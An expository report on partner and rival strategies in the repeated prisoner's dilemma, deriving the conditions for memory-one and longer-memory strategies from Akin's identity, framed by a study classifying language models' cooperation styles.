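# Partner and rival strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and what they show about language models

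## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and strategies that remember one round

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is a standard model of cooperation between parties who meet many times. Partners and rivals are two classes of strategy for this game. A partner cooperates fully with its own copy, and no opponent can earn more against it than through full mutual cooperation. A rival never earns less than its opponent. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) applied both labels to language models because people increasingly rely on these models for decisions that affect others, and because the labels describe how a strategy would fare against any opponent.

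### One round and many rounds

In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D), without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each receives R points; if both defect, each receives P. If only one defects, the defector receives T, the temptation, and the cooperator receives S, the sucker's payoff. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Unless stated otherwise, this report uses T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the values Robert Axelrod used in his 1980 computer tournaments and Pal and colleagues kept for their main experiment.

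With these numbers, defecting scores more than cooperating whatever the other player does. It earns 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Two players who both defect for this reason get 1 point each, though they would have got 3 each by cooperating. Researchers usually add a second condition, 2R > T + S, which ensures that players score more by cooperating every round than by taking turns exploiting each other. Here, taking turns would give each player an average of 2.5 points a round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation.

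In the 1950s, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had colleagues at the RAND Corporation play such a game repeatedly. The players seemed to cooperate more as the rounds went by, rather than settling on defection. John Nash objected that several rounds between the same two people are a different game, and he was right, because each player can reward or punish what the other did in earlier rounds.

To model this, let the game end with probability w after each round. It then lasts 1/w rounds on average, so 100 rounds at w = 0.01 and a single round at w = 1. At w = 0 the game never ends, and only the long-run average per round counts. (Many papers use the continuation probability δ = 1 − w instead.)

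Suppose one player cooperates until the first defection and defects ever after. An opponent who always cooperates earns 3 points a round. An opponent who defects at once earns 5 points in the first round and at most 1 in each later round. If w is the chance that any given round is the last, this opponent averages at most 5w + 1(1 − w) = 1 + 4w points a round. Defection therefore gains nothing when w is at most 1/2, which means the players can expect at least two rounds. When w is higher, the threat of later punishment is too weak to keep a selfish player cooperating.

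The random ending matters because if both players knew which round was last, each would do better to defect in it, with no later round for punishment. Expecting this, they would have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

### Five probabilities

A full strategy for the repeated game prescribes a move after every possible history, and there are about a million possible histories of ten rounds. Much of the research therefore concerns memory-one strategies, which depend only on the last round. Such a strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, written (p0; pCC, pCD, pDC, pDD). The first, p0, applies in the opening round. The other four apply after each possible outcome of the previous round, with the player's own move written first, so pCD applies when the player cooperated and the opponent defected. If all five probabilities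 are 0 or 1, the strategy is deterministic.

Seven memory-one strategies come up constantly, and Pal and colleagues used them as landmarks for the behaviour of language models.

| Strategy | p0 | pCC | pCD | pDC | pDD | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Cooperates whatever happens |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Defects whatever happens |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Cooperates first, then copies the opponent's last move |
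| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | q | 1 | q | Follows tit-for-tat, but forgives a defection with probability q |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Repeats its move after 5 or 3 points, changes it after 1 or 0 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Cooperates until either player defects, then defects for good |
| Forgiver | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Answers each exploitation with one defection, then cooperates again |

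Small differences in this table have large effects. Forgiver differs from tit-for-tat only in pDD, and win-stay, lose-shift differs from grim trigger only in that same entry. Two players who have both just defected keep defecting forever under tit-for-tat or grim trigger, but return to cooperation in the next round under forgiver or win-stay, lose-shift.

### From two strategies to two payoffs

When two memory-one strategies play each other, each round ends in one of four states, CC, CD, DC or DD, with the first player's move written first. The state determines each player's probability of cooperating in the next round, and therefore the probability of each possible next state. Because these probabilities depend only on the current state, the sequence of states is a Markov chain.

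A round that is CD for the first player is DC for the second, so after it the first player cooperates with probability pCD from their own strategy, and the second with probability pDC from theirs. In a worked example from the textbook chapter *Direct Reciprocity*, the first player cooperates with probability 0.9 after the opponent cooperates and 0.3 after the opponent defects, and the second player with probabilities 0.7 and 0.1. After CD, the next round is CC with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, CD with 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, DC with 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and DD with 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. These four probabilities form one row of the transition matrix M, and the other three states give the remaining rows.

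For w above 0, write v for the row of four probabilities with which the first round comes out as CC, CD, DC or DD, and g for the column of points (R, S, T, P) that the first player receives in these states. The odds in round t are v multiplied t − 1 times by M. Round t takes place with probability (1 − w)^(t−1), and the game has 1/w rounds on average, so the first player's expected payoff per round is

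π = w [ v g + (1 − w) v M g + (1 − w)² v M² g + … ] = w v [ I − (1 − w) M ]⁻¹ g,

where I is the identity matrix. The second step merely sums a geometric series. Swapping S and T in g gives the payoff of the second player.

At w = 0 the formula no longer applies, and the average payoffs depend instead on the long-run share of rounds in each state. In the textbook example every state can follow every other, so the long-run shares are the same whatever the starting state: 24.6% of rounds in CC, 31.6% in CD, 19.1% in DC and 24.6% in DD. These are the shares that multiplication by M leaves unchanged. The first player averages 1.94 points per round, and the less forgiving second player averages 2.57.

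Deterministic strategies are harder to handle, because a game between them can get stuck in one state or one cycle, and the first round may decide which. Pal and colleagues give the example of two players who follow tit-for-tat after the first round, but cooperate in that round with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. They cooperate forever with probability 0.24, defect forever with probability 0.24, and take turns exploiting each other with probability 0.52. These outcomes give each player an average of 3, 1 and 2.5 points a round respectively, so the expected payoff is 2.26 points a round.

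Many earlier studies of the endless game assume that players occasionally make an execution error, doing the opposite of what their strategy prescribes. These errors end every such cycle and make the opening move irrelevant. Pal and colleagues assume no errors, so in their calculations p0 can still matter at w = 0, and a strategy may earn a different payoff than it would in a study with errors.

Now take generous tit-for-tat with q = 1/3, so that it forgives a third of all defections, and let it play against always defect. The opponent never cooperates, so only CD and DD can occur. In both states the opponent has just defected, and generous tit-for-tat cooperates next with probability 1/3. After the opening round the game is thus in CD a third of the time and in DD two thirds of the time. At w = 0 the two averages are

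- for generous tit-for-tat, 1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 1 = 2/3;
- for always defect, 1/3 × 5 + 2/3 × 1 = 7/3.

When w is above 0, the opening round has weight w, and generous tit-for-tat always cooperates in that round. Its payoff falls to (1 − w) × 2/3, while the defector's rises to 5w + (1 − w) × 7/3. At w = 0.01, the payoffs are 0.66 for generous tit-for-tat and 2.36 for the defector.

The defector easily outscores generous tit-for-tat, but it earns less than the 3 points a round it would have earned by cooperating.

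### Nash equilibrium and the 32 opponents

In a Nash equilibrium no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Pal and colleagues apply the idea to a single strategy σ, playing against its own copy. If π(a, b) stands for the payoff of strategy a against strategy b, then σ is a Nash equilibrium strategy when

π(σ, σ) ≥ π(σ′, σ) for every strategy σ′.

A strategy σ is a Nash equilibrium if no opponent earns more against σ than σ earns against its copy. Always cooperate does not meet this condition, because a defector gets 5 points a round against it while a copy gets 3. Always defect meets it for every w, because no opponent can get more than the 1 point a round that a copy gets. A Nash equilibrium strategy therefore need not be cooperative, so the definition of a partner also requires copies to cooperate fully with each other.

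Checking every strategy is difficult because an opponent might remember the whole game, count rounds or toss coins, and testing only a few obvious opponents can mislead. Generous tit-for-tat with q = 1/3 is not a Nash equilibrium strategy at a stopping probability of w = 0.01, even though always defect earns only 2.36 points a round against it and a copy earns 3. An opponent who alternates, starting with a defection, does better than the copy. Each defection meets cooperation and earns 5 points. Each cooperative move comes just after a defection, so generous tit-for-tat cooperates in that round only a third of the time, and the move earns 1 point on average. The sequence 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on averages (6 − w)/(2 − w) points a round, which is exactly 3 at w = 0 but 3.01 at w = 0.01.

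In *Should I Remember More Than You?*, Levínský, Neyman and Zelený (2020) proved that the search for a best reply to a fixed memory-one strategy can be limited to a short list. The memory-one player's next move depends only on the last outcome, so the opponent's prospects after, say, CD are the same whatever happened earlier, and a longer memory doesn't help. The opponent therefore faces a decision problem with five situations (the opening round and the four possible outcomes of the previous round) and two possible moves in each. This is a Markov decision process, and results by Blackwell and Derman from the 1960s guarantee that it has an optimal plan with one definite move for each situation. Randomising between two moves cannot improve on this plan, because it earns only a weighted average of what the moves would earn separately.

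A player who chooses between two moves in each of five situations has 2⁵ = 32 possible plans, and these are the deterministic memory-one strategies. Four of them amount to always defect, because a player who opens with defection and defects after DC and DD never reaches CC or CD. If none of the 32 earns more against σ than σ earns against its copy, no other opponent does either. This theorem covers games with w above 0 and long-run averages at w = 0. In the endless game, the best of the 32 opponents earns exactly 3 against generous tit-for-tat with q = 1/3. Generous tit-for-tat earns the same against its copy, so it passes the test, but any higher score by an opponent would make it fail.

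According to Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2025), earlier work had already shown that a strategy with a memory of n rounds has a best reply with the same memory. Levínský and colleagues extended this result to games with discounting, which here means w above 0, and showed that the best reply need not randomise. Their theorem requires a memory that the player can update each round from its previous content and the latest outcome. A player who recalled only the round before last would not meet this condition, because they would also have to store the latest outcome until it was needed. Memory of the last round meets it, and so does memory of the last two, although the list of opponents then grows from 32 to 2²¹, or about two million.

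Pal and colleagues use the same list of 32 opponents to find rivals. A strategy is a rival if no opponent can earn more points than it does, so each round's score is the opponent's points minus the strategy's. The opponent gains 5 for exploiting the strategy, loses 5 for being exploited and gets 0 otherwise. This is again a decision problem with five situations, so if none of the 32 opponents achieves a positive score, no other opponent can.

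A best reply shows only the most an opponent can gain. Mapping every result a strategy allows requires both players' payoffs against every opponent. *Payoff equivalence and complete strategy spaces of direct reciprocity* (LaPorte, Hilbe and colleagues, 2026) proves for w above 0 that, whatever opponent a memory-one strategy faces, some memory-one opponent would produce the same payoffs for both players. William Press and Freeman Dyson had described the corresponding property of the endless game in 2012. A researcher who wants to find every pair of payoffs that a memory-one strategy permits can therefore ignore opponents with longer memories. Checking only the 32 deterministic opponents is not enough, because the equivalent memory-one opponent may have to randomise.

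## Partner strategies: full cooperation that no opponent can profit from exploiting

A partner has to protect full cooperation from exploitation, and researchers have defined this protection in two ways. The weak definition requires that no opponent can earn more than R against a partner. The strict definition adds that an opponent can earn exactly R only if the partner also earns R.

### Good strategies, partners and mild partners

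Both definitions go back to the mathematician Ethan Akin. His *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) studies the endless game and focuses on memory-one strategies that always cooperate after mutual cooperation (pCC = 1). He called such a strategy "good" if an opponent can earn R or more against it only when both players earn exactly R. He called it "of Nash type" if no opponent can earn more than R against it. Every good strategy is of Nash type, but the reverse does not hold, because an opponent may be able to earn R while the player earns much less. Akin also required cooperation in the first round, since two copies might otherwise never reach mutual cooperation.

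In *Good Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2016), Akin recalls learning from Mike Shub that Steve Smale had already used the word "good" in 1980, for strategies that summarise past outcomes in an entirely different way. Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund replaced "good" with "partner" in *Partners or rivals?* (2015) because they found "good" too general. A partner strategy is never the first to defect, and whenever it earns less than R, its opponent does too.

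This is equivalent to Akin's strict requirement. If an opponent earns at least R, the partner must also earn at least R, and because the two players' average payoffs can't add up to more than 2R, both earn exactly R. Hilbe and colleagues also defined a "mild partner", a strategy that is never the first to defect and against which no opponent earns more than R. They showed that the mild partners are exactly the strategies that never defect first and support mutual cooperation in a Nash equilibrium.

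Later papers use "partner" in the weaker sense. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) defines a partner as a strategy that never defects first and "can sustain full cooperation as a Nash equilibrium". In 2015 such a strategy would have been called a mild partner. Two of the paper's four authors, Akin and Hilbe, had both written down the strict definition earlier. Pal and colleagues also use the weaker sense when they classify language models.

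### Akin's identity

The conditions for both senses rest on the fact that a player who switches from cooperation to defection has to switch back before doing so again. Even over a long game, the numbers of switches in the two directions therefore differ by at most one.

Let vCC, vCD, vDC and vDD be the long-run shares of rounds in each state, with the player's own move first. After CC or CD the player has just cooperated, and switches to defection with probability 1 − pCC or 1 − pCD. After DC or DD the player has just defected, and switches to cooperation with probability pDC or pDD. Since both kinds of switch are equally common,

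(1 − pCC) vCC + (1 − pCD) vCD = pDC vDC + pDD vDD.

This is Akin's identity. The proof uses the fact that the player cooperates in a given round exactly when that round is CC or CD. The chance of cooperating in the next round is the sum of the four state probabilities, each multiplied by the matching entry of the strategy. Over n rounds, the changes in this chance add up to the difference between the last value and the first, which is at most 1, so the average change per round approaches 0 as n grows. Akin took this proof from Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund and credited them with the result, but later authors named it after him.

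The proof holds for any opponent, even one that remembers the whole game, and it doesn't use the payoffs. As a check, when generous tit-for-tat with q = 1/3 plays always defect, a third of the rounds are CD and two thirds are DD. The left side is then 2/3 × 1/3 and the right side is 1/3 × 2/3, so both equal 2/9.

When the game can end, early rounds count for more than late ones, and the opening move leaves a trace. With d = 1 − w, the opening round has weight w in the average, and each later round has d times the weight of the round before it. The share of rounds in which the player cooperates is therefore

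vCC + vCD = w p0 + d (pCC vCC + pCD vCD + pDC vDC + pDD vDD).

Hilbe and colleagues proved this version in 2015. At w = 0 it becomes the identity above.

### From the identity to the conditions

Compare what an opponent earns with the R points a round they would get from full cooperation. They gain T − R in every CD round, when they exploit the player. They lose R − S in every DC round and R − P in every DD round. The opponent's payoff minus R is thus

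(T − R) vCD − (R − S) vDC − (R − P) vDD,

or 2vCD − 3vDC − 2vDD with the usual payoffs. The identity ties the profitable rounds to the costly ones. If pCC = 1 and pCD is below 1, then vCD = (pDC vDC + pDD vDD)/(1 − pCD) at w = 0. Substituting this gives

[ (T − R) pDC/(1 − pCD) − (R − S) ] vDC + [ (T − R) pDD/(1 − pCD) − (R − P) ] vDD.

The shares vDC and vDD cannot be negative, so no opponent earns more than R as long as neither bracket is positive. That is the case when

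(T − R)/(R − S) · pDC ≤ 1 − pCD and (T − R)/(R − P) · pDD ≤ 1 − pCD.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the conditions are ⅔ pDC ≤ 1 − pCD and pDD ≤ 1 − pCD. A strategy that meets both is a partner in the weak sense.

The strict sense requires both inequalities to be strict. Both brackets are then negative, so an opponent can earn R or more only if vDC and vDD are both zero. The identity then implies that vCD is also zero, which leaves only mutual cooperation, and both players earn R.

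Two opponents are enough to show that these conditions are also necessary. The first, always defect, never produces a DC round, so its profit depends only on the bracket with pDD. The second, an occasional defector, defects in the opening round and after mutual cooperation, and cooperates otherwise. It never defects twice in a row, and against a player who never defects first it produces no DD rounds, so its profit depends only on the bracket with pDC. If a bracket is positive, the corresponding opponent earns more than R. If it is zero, that opponent earns exactly R while the player earns less. So for a memory-one strategy with p0 = pCC = 1, only these two of the 32 opponents need to be checked.

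Requiring pCD to be below 1 excludes players who open with cooperation and keep cooperating even when exploited, so that a defector earns 5 points a round against them. Without this requirement, the inequalities would wrongly admit one such strategy, with pCC = pCD = 1 and pDC = pDD = 0, which Akin calls Repeat because it always repeats its own last move.

The inequalities mean that a defector loses at least as much during punishment as it gains by exploiting the player, both measured against mutual cooperation. Once always defect starts exploiting the player, the player keeps cooperating for 1/(1 − pCD) rounds on average, and the defector gains 2 points in each. The player then defects for 1/pDD rounds on average, and the defector loses 2 points in each. The defector makes no profit if 2/(1 − pCD) is at most 2/pDD, which is the condition on pDD. The occasional defector also exploits the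 player 1/(1 − pCD) times on average before punishment starts, but it cooperates throughout the punishment, which lasts 1/pDC rounds on average, and loses 3 points in each. This gives the condition on pDC.

Neither condition is very demanding. A strategy with pCD, pDC and pDD chosen at random between 0 and 1 meets both with probability 23/54, or about 43%. A randomly chosen strategy is much less likely to have pCC at exactly 1.

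With w above 0 and p0 = pCC = 1, the same steps lead to

(T − R)(1 − d + d·pDC) ≤ (R − S)·d·(1 − pCD) and

(T − R)(1 − d + d·pDD) ≤ (R − P)·d·(1 − pCD).

These conditions match those in the 2015 paper by Hilbe and colleagues, who move all the terms of each inequality to one side. This gives two quantities, B1 for pDD and B2 for pDC, which must both be negative for a partner and at most zero for a mild partner. Setting d = 1 gives Akin's conditions.

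Comparing the two versions shows why short games make partnership harder. The chance that a punishment stops rises from pDD to w + d·pDD, because the end of the game also ends the punishment. The chance that an exploitation leads to punishment falls from 1 − pCD to d(1 − pCD), because there may be no next round. A player has to make up for both changes by forgiving less. The least forgiving strategy is grim trigger, with pCD = pDC = pDD = 0, so if it is not a partner at some value of w, no other memory-one strategy is either.

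### Which of the familiar strategies are partners

Putting the seven landmark strategies into the conditions gives these ranges for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Strategy | Partner in the weak sense | Partner in the strict sense |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Never | Never |
| Always defect | Never | Never |
| Tit-for-tat | w ≤ 1/3 | w < 1/3 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | q ≤ 1 − 2/(3(1 − w)) | q < 1 − 2/(3(1 − w)) |
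| Win-stay, lose-shift | Only at w = 0 | Never |
| Grim trigger | w ≤ 1/2 | w < 1/2 |
| Forgiver | Only at w = 0 | Never |

Grim trigger again needs games of at least two rounds on average. Tit-for-tat needs at least three, because it returns to cooperation as soon as the opponent does. At w = 1/3, the occasional defector earns 5, 0 and 3 points in turn against tit-for-tat, which averages exactly 3 after weighting the rounds.

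The limit on how often generous tit-for-tat can forgive follows from considering a single defection. Defecting against a cooperator gains the opponent 2 points. If the opponent cooperates again in the next round, generous tit-for-tat defects with probability 1 − q, and the opponent then gets 0 instead of 3. The expected loss of 3(1 − q) is at least as large as the gain only if q is at most 1/3. When w is above 0, the game may end before the next round, so the limit on q falls to 0.327 at w = 0.01, 0.259 at w = 0.1, 0.167 at w = 0.2 and 0 at w = 1/3. If we tested only against always defect, the limit at w = 0 would be 1/2.

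Win-stay, lose-shift and Forgiver both have pCD = 0 and pDD = 1, so they meet the condition on pDD with equality at w = 0 and violate it at any higher w. Hilbe and colleagues reach the same result for win-stay, lose-shift by another formula. It is a strict partner only if the continuation probability exceeds (T − R)/(R − P), which is 2/2 = 1 here.

That result depends on the payoffs, so a strategy can become a partner or stop being one even if its five probabilities stay the same. In the donation game, a common version of the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator gives up c points to give the other player a larger number, b. The payoffs are T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. With b = 3 and c = 1, a player scores 1 point more by exploiting a cooperator than from mutual cooperation, and 2 points less from mutual defection. Win-stay, lose-shift and Forgiver are then partners in the strict sense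 for every w below 1/2.

*Direct reciprocity in asynchronous interactions* (2025) gives the conditions for a strategy to be a partner, in the weak sense, in a donation game where the players do not move at the same time. For a fixed environment, the conditions are c/b · pDC ≤ 1 − pCD and c/(b − c) · pDD ≤ 1 − pCD. Akin's conditions yield the same inequalities for simultaneous moves, so in this case the conditions depend on the payoffs but not on whether the players move simultaneously.

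### Forgiver and the choice between the two senses

When Forgiver plays against always defect in the endless game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it cooperates in the first round and answers the opponent's defection by defecting in the second. After mutual defection it cooperates again, and the cycle repeats. The defector earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, an average of 3, while Forgiver earns 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, an average of 0.5.

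An unconditional defector gets exactly what it would get by cooperating with Forgiver, so Forgiver is a partner in the weak sense. Forgiver is not a partner in the strict sense, because the defector earns R, which is 3 points a round, while Forgiver earns half a point. Win-stay, lose-shift ends up in the same cycle with the same payoffs. Any player that gives an unconditional defector an average of 3 points a round also averages half a point, because the defector must exploit it in half the rounds and both must defect in the other half.

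A weak partner can be even more exposed. If pCD = 1/3, pDC = 1 and pDD = 2/3, both conditions hold with equality at w = 0, and every opponent earns exactly 3 points a round whatever they do. Game theorists call a strategy that fixes the opponent's payoff an equalizer. This one gives opponents no reason to prefer cooperation or defection, so someone who defects out of habit would see nothing in their own payoffs that might lead them to change.

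The strict sense is therefore the better definition of generosity that no one can abuse. It guarantees that an opponent who leaves the partner with less than R also gets less than R. The weak sense guarantees only that once both players cooperate fully, neither can gain by stopping. That is enough to keep cooperation going among players who already cooperate, but it doesn't protect a player from an opponent who is indifferent between cooperating and stopping.

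The weak sense is still worth studying because it is the ordinary notion of equilibrium applied to cooperation, and because indifference can help when players make mistakes. Glynatsi and colleagues found a set of equalizers that sustain cooperation in the donation game despite execution errors. Generous tit-for-tat is the only one of them that reacts to just the opponent's last move. Whether other partners can also sustain cooperation despite these errors is an open question.

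The difference between the two senses can also be very small in practice. Lowering Forgiver's pDD from 1 to 0.99 makes it a strict partner at w = 0, but always defect still earns 2.99 points a round against it, down from 3, while Forgiver still earns only 0.50. Compared with mutual cooperation, the opponent gives up 0.01 points a round and the player loses 2.5. When always defect plays tit-for-tat, each earns 1 point a round, so each loses 2. The altered Forgiver and tit-for-tat are both strict partners, but tit-for-tat is far better protected. An assessment of how safe a player's generosity is should therefore consider how much an opponent gives up by exploiting it, as well as whether the player is a partner or a strict partner.

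A partner need not be generous. Grim trigger is a strict partner at w = 0, although it never forgives. Akin gives the example of an opponent that defects against it once and then always cooperates. Grim trigger keeps defecting, so in the long run it earns 5 points a round and its opponent earns 0. Both senses of "partner" limit what the opponent can earn but allow the partner to earn more than R. Some partners, including the generous zero-determinant strategies, never earn more than their opponents, but neither sense requires this.

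### Partners that remember more rounds

A player who remembers only one round cannot tell an isolated defection from the latest in a long series. Glynatsi and colleagues therefore looked for partners among strategies that react to the opponent's last n moves and ignore the player's own. They studied the infinitely repeated game, used the weak sense of "partner", and stated most of their results for the donation game.

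Finding a best reply is much easier here than for memory strategies in general. The player responds only to the opponent's last n moves, so the opponent needs no other information, and at least one best reply is a fixed rule that depends only on those moves. There are 16 such rules for n = 2 and 256 for n = 3, compared with about two million deterministic opponents when a strategy may depend on both players' last two moves. An opponent whose rule depends only on its own moves ends up repeating a sequence, such as cooperate, cooperate, defect.

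Let s be the share of defections in the sequence, and a the average chance that the player cooperates while the opponent repeats it. The opponent receives b in a share a of the rounds and pays c in a share 1 − s. Their payoff is ab − (1 − s)c, and it doesn't exceed the cooperative payoff b − c if

a ≤ 1 − s · c/b.

All the conditions for partners in the donation game are instances of this inequality. For n = 1, constant defection is the only sequence to check. A partner always cooperates after cooperation, and it cooperates with probability at most 1 − c/b after a defection.

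For n = 2, write rCD for the chance of cooperating after the opponent has cooperated and then defected, with the older move first. (The letters now refer to two moves by the opponent, not to one move by each player.) A strategy is a partner exactly when

rCC = 1, (rCD + rDC)/2 ≤ 1 − c/(2b) and rDD ≤ 1 − c/b.

The limit on the average of rCD and rDC comes from an opponent who alternates between cooperation and defection, and the limit on rDD comes from one who always defects. Tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, has rCD = rDC = 1. It is never a partner when the cost is positive, because an opponent who alternates never triggers its punishment. A strategy that overlooks a defection at first can still be a partner if it responds one round later. For example, with b = 3 and c = 1, rCD can be 1 as long as rDC is at most 2/3.

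For n = 3, a partner always cooperates after three cooperative moves, and five sequences set the remaining limits.

| Sequence the opponent repeats | Opponent's last three moves in each round of the cycle | Highest average chance of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| CD | CDC, DCD | 1 − c/(2b) |
| CCD | CCD, CDC, DCC | 1 − c/(3b) |
| CDD | CDD, DCD, DDC | 1 − 2c/(3b) |
| CCDD | CCD, CDD, DDC, DCC | 1 − c/(2b) |
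| D | DDD | 1 − c/b |

The number of conditions grows with n, and Glynatsi and colleagues did not write them out beyond n = 3. They did find a formula for every n by considering players who react only to how many of the opponent's last n moves were defections. Such a player is a partner if they always cooperate after no defections, and cooperate with probability at most

1 − (k/n) · c/b

after k defections. No opponent can earn more than b − c against them, even with a longer memory. Counting doesn't reduce the amount a player has to remember, however. To update the count they must know whether the move that drops out of memory was a defection, so they still need the exact order of the last n moves.

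Under the formula, an opponent who defects once saves c but loses at least that much in expected benefit later, whatever the value of n. The partner remembers the defection for n rounds and lowers its chance of cooperating by at least c/(nb) in each, so the opponent's expected loss is at least n × c/(nb) × b = c. With b = 3, c = 1 and ten rounds of memory, a partner may lower its chance of cooperating by only 1/30 after one defection, but it has to do so in each of the ten rounds.

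This calculation works because defecting in the donation game saves c whatever the other player does. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. Strategies that remember two rounds must then meet more conditions, and two test sequences are no longer enough to check them.

Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026), in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*, return to one round of memory but let players choose from any finite number of moves. Their players react only to the opponent's last move, and the game never ends. They assume that each payoff is the sum of one part that depends on the player's own move and another that depends on the opponent's, as in the donation game. Akin's identity still holds, because a player takes up each move as often as they abandon it. As a result, a partner only has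 to withstand opponents who make the same move in every round.

In their main example, players can also choose a moderate form of cooperation, which costs c₂ and gives the other player b₂, both less than the cost c₁ and benefit b₁ of full cooperation. A partner always answers full cooperation with full cooperation. After any lesser move it cooperates fully with some probability x and moderately with some probability y, which may differ between the two lesser moves. The conditions are

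b₁x + b₂y − c₂ ≤ b₁ − c₁ after moderation, and b₁x + b₂y ≤ b₁ − c₁ after defection.

If b₂ is negative, the middle option becomes a costly punishment. The conditions are then easier to meet because a partner can respond to defection with a move that harms the opponent more than defection would.

If b₁ = 3, b₂ = 2, c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0.5, a partner can give at most 2.5 points in response to moderation and 2 points in response to defection. A player who answers both with moderation gives the opponent 2 points either way, and so only just qualifies as a partner in the weak sense. An opponent who always defects then earns 2 points a round, the same as under full cooperation, while the player gets nothing back and loses half a point a round.

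## Rival strategies: never earning less than the opponent

A rival earns at least as much as its opponent, whoever the opponent is. A partner limits what its opponent can earn, but the opponent may still earn more than the partner does. For example, always defect earns more than generous tit-for-tat when the two play each other.

Hilbe and colleagues defined this property in 2015 and called it "competitive", thinking of players who want to do better than the other player, or at least as well. *Unbeatable imitation* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2012) used an older term, "unbeatable", for rules that no opponent can exploit as a "money pump" by building up an ever larger lead. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (Murase and Baek, 2020) treats both words as synonyms of "rival" and adds a third, "defensible". The terms are close in meaning, but "unbeatable" concerns the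 total lead, while "rival" concerns the average payoff per round. This difference matters for strategies that are slow to retaliate.

### Who exploits whom more often

Two players earn the same in a round of mutual cooperation, and the same in a round of mutual defection. Only exploitation separates them, so the player's payoff minus the opponent's is

(T − S)(vDC − vCD),

or 5(vDC − vCD) with the usual payoffs. A rival is therefore a strategy that exploits every opponent at least as often as the opponent exploits it. At w = 0, a memory-one strategy has this property if

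pDD = 0, pCD + pDC ≤ 1 and pCD < 1.

The proof again uses Akin's identity, the balance between switches into and out of cooperation. With pDD = 0 it becomes

(1 − pCC) vCC + (1 − pCD) vCD = pDC vDC.

The first term cannot be negative, so (1 − pCD) vCD is at most pDC vDC. pDC is at most 1 − pCD, so (1 − pCD) vCD ≤ (1 − pCD) vDC. Dividing by 1 − pCD, which is positive, gives vCD ≤ vDC.

The condition pDD = 0 means that a rival never cooperates after mutual defection. If it did even occasionally, an opponent that always defects would earn more than the rival each time, and the rival could never make up the difference because that opponent never cooperates.

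The condition pCD + pDC ≤ 1 limits how often a rival can be exploited after exploiting its opponent. Against an opponent that cooperates only after mutual defection, the rival exploits the opponent once and then cooperates with probability pDC. If it does cooperate, the opponent exploits it for 1/(1 − pCD) rounds on average, until the rival defects again and the cycle starts over. For each round in which the rival exploits the opponent, the opponent therefore exploits the rival in pDC/(1 − pCD) rounds on average, which is at most 1 exactly when pCD + pDC ≤ 1. Tit-for-tat is exactly at the limit, because it is exploited once for each time it exploits the opponent. A player with pCD = 0.5 and pDC = 0.8 is exploited 1.6 times as often as it exploits the opponent, and earns 0.83 points a round less.

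The last condition, pCD < 1, means that a rival must sooner or later stop cooperating with someone who exploits it. As with partners, this excludes Repeat, which always defect could exploit forever after an opening cooperation. (If Repeat opens with defection, it never cooperates at all, and it is a rival for the same reason as always defect.)

The conditions allow any value of pCC. An opponent can get ahead by defecting after mutual cooperation, but once both players are defecting, the opponent can get the rival to cooperate again only by first cooperating while the rival defects, and the rival earns more in that round.

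A memory-one strategy that is not a rival earns less than at least one of two opponents: always defect, and the strategy that cooperates only after mutual defection. A researcher therefore needs to check only these two of the 32 deterministic opponents. If pDD is 0 and the other probabilities are random, a strategy meets the remaining conditions half the time, but a randomly chosen strategy almost never has pDD at exactly 0.

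The conditions for a memory-one strategy to be a rival depend on w but not on the payoffs, because T exceeds S in every prisoner's dilemma, although Pal and colleagues write that membership in their classes depends on both. A larger temptation can stop a memory-one strategy from being a partner, but not from being a rival.

### Why the first move matters

For games that can end, Hilbe and colleagues derived the conditions

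p0 = 0, pDD = 0 and d(pCD + pDC) ≤ 1,

where d is again 1 − w. Setting d = 1 turns the last condition into the one above. The condition on p0 then disappears, because the opening round has no weight in the endless game. The requirement that pCD be below 1 appears only at w = 0. The proof divides by 1 − d·pCD, which is always positive when w is above 0 but can be zero in the endless game.

A rival must open with defection because its opponent might be always defect. Suppose the player has pDD = 0 but cooperates in the first round with probability p0. Always defect then finishes ahead by

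5w·p0/(1 − d·pCD)

points a round, and the player never gets a chance to catch up. For ordinary tit-for-tat and grim trigger, which have p0 = 1 and pCD = 0, the deficit is 5w. At w = 0.01 each earns 0.99 points a round and always defect earns 1.04. Both strategies therefore stop being rivals as soon as w is above 0, even though they lose only 5 points over the whole game, however long it lasts.

*When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?* by Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013) proves why tit-for-tat never falls more than 5 points behind in the prisoner's dilemma. The opponent's lead grows by 5 points each time the opponent defects and shrinks by 5 each time tit-for-tat defects, so it stays the same when both do. After the first round, tit-for-tat copies the opponent's previous move, so it cancels each of the opponent's defections one round later, except a defection in the last round. If tit-for-tat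 opens with cooperation, it therefore finishes 5 points behind an opponent who defects in the last round, and level with any other.

Suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects first and then copies the opponent's previous move, finishes level with its opponent or 5 points ahead. It is a rival for every w, but two copies of it defect in every round and earn 1 point a round each, compared with 3 for two copies of ordinary tit-for-tat.

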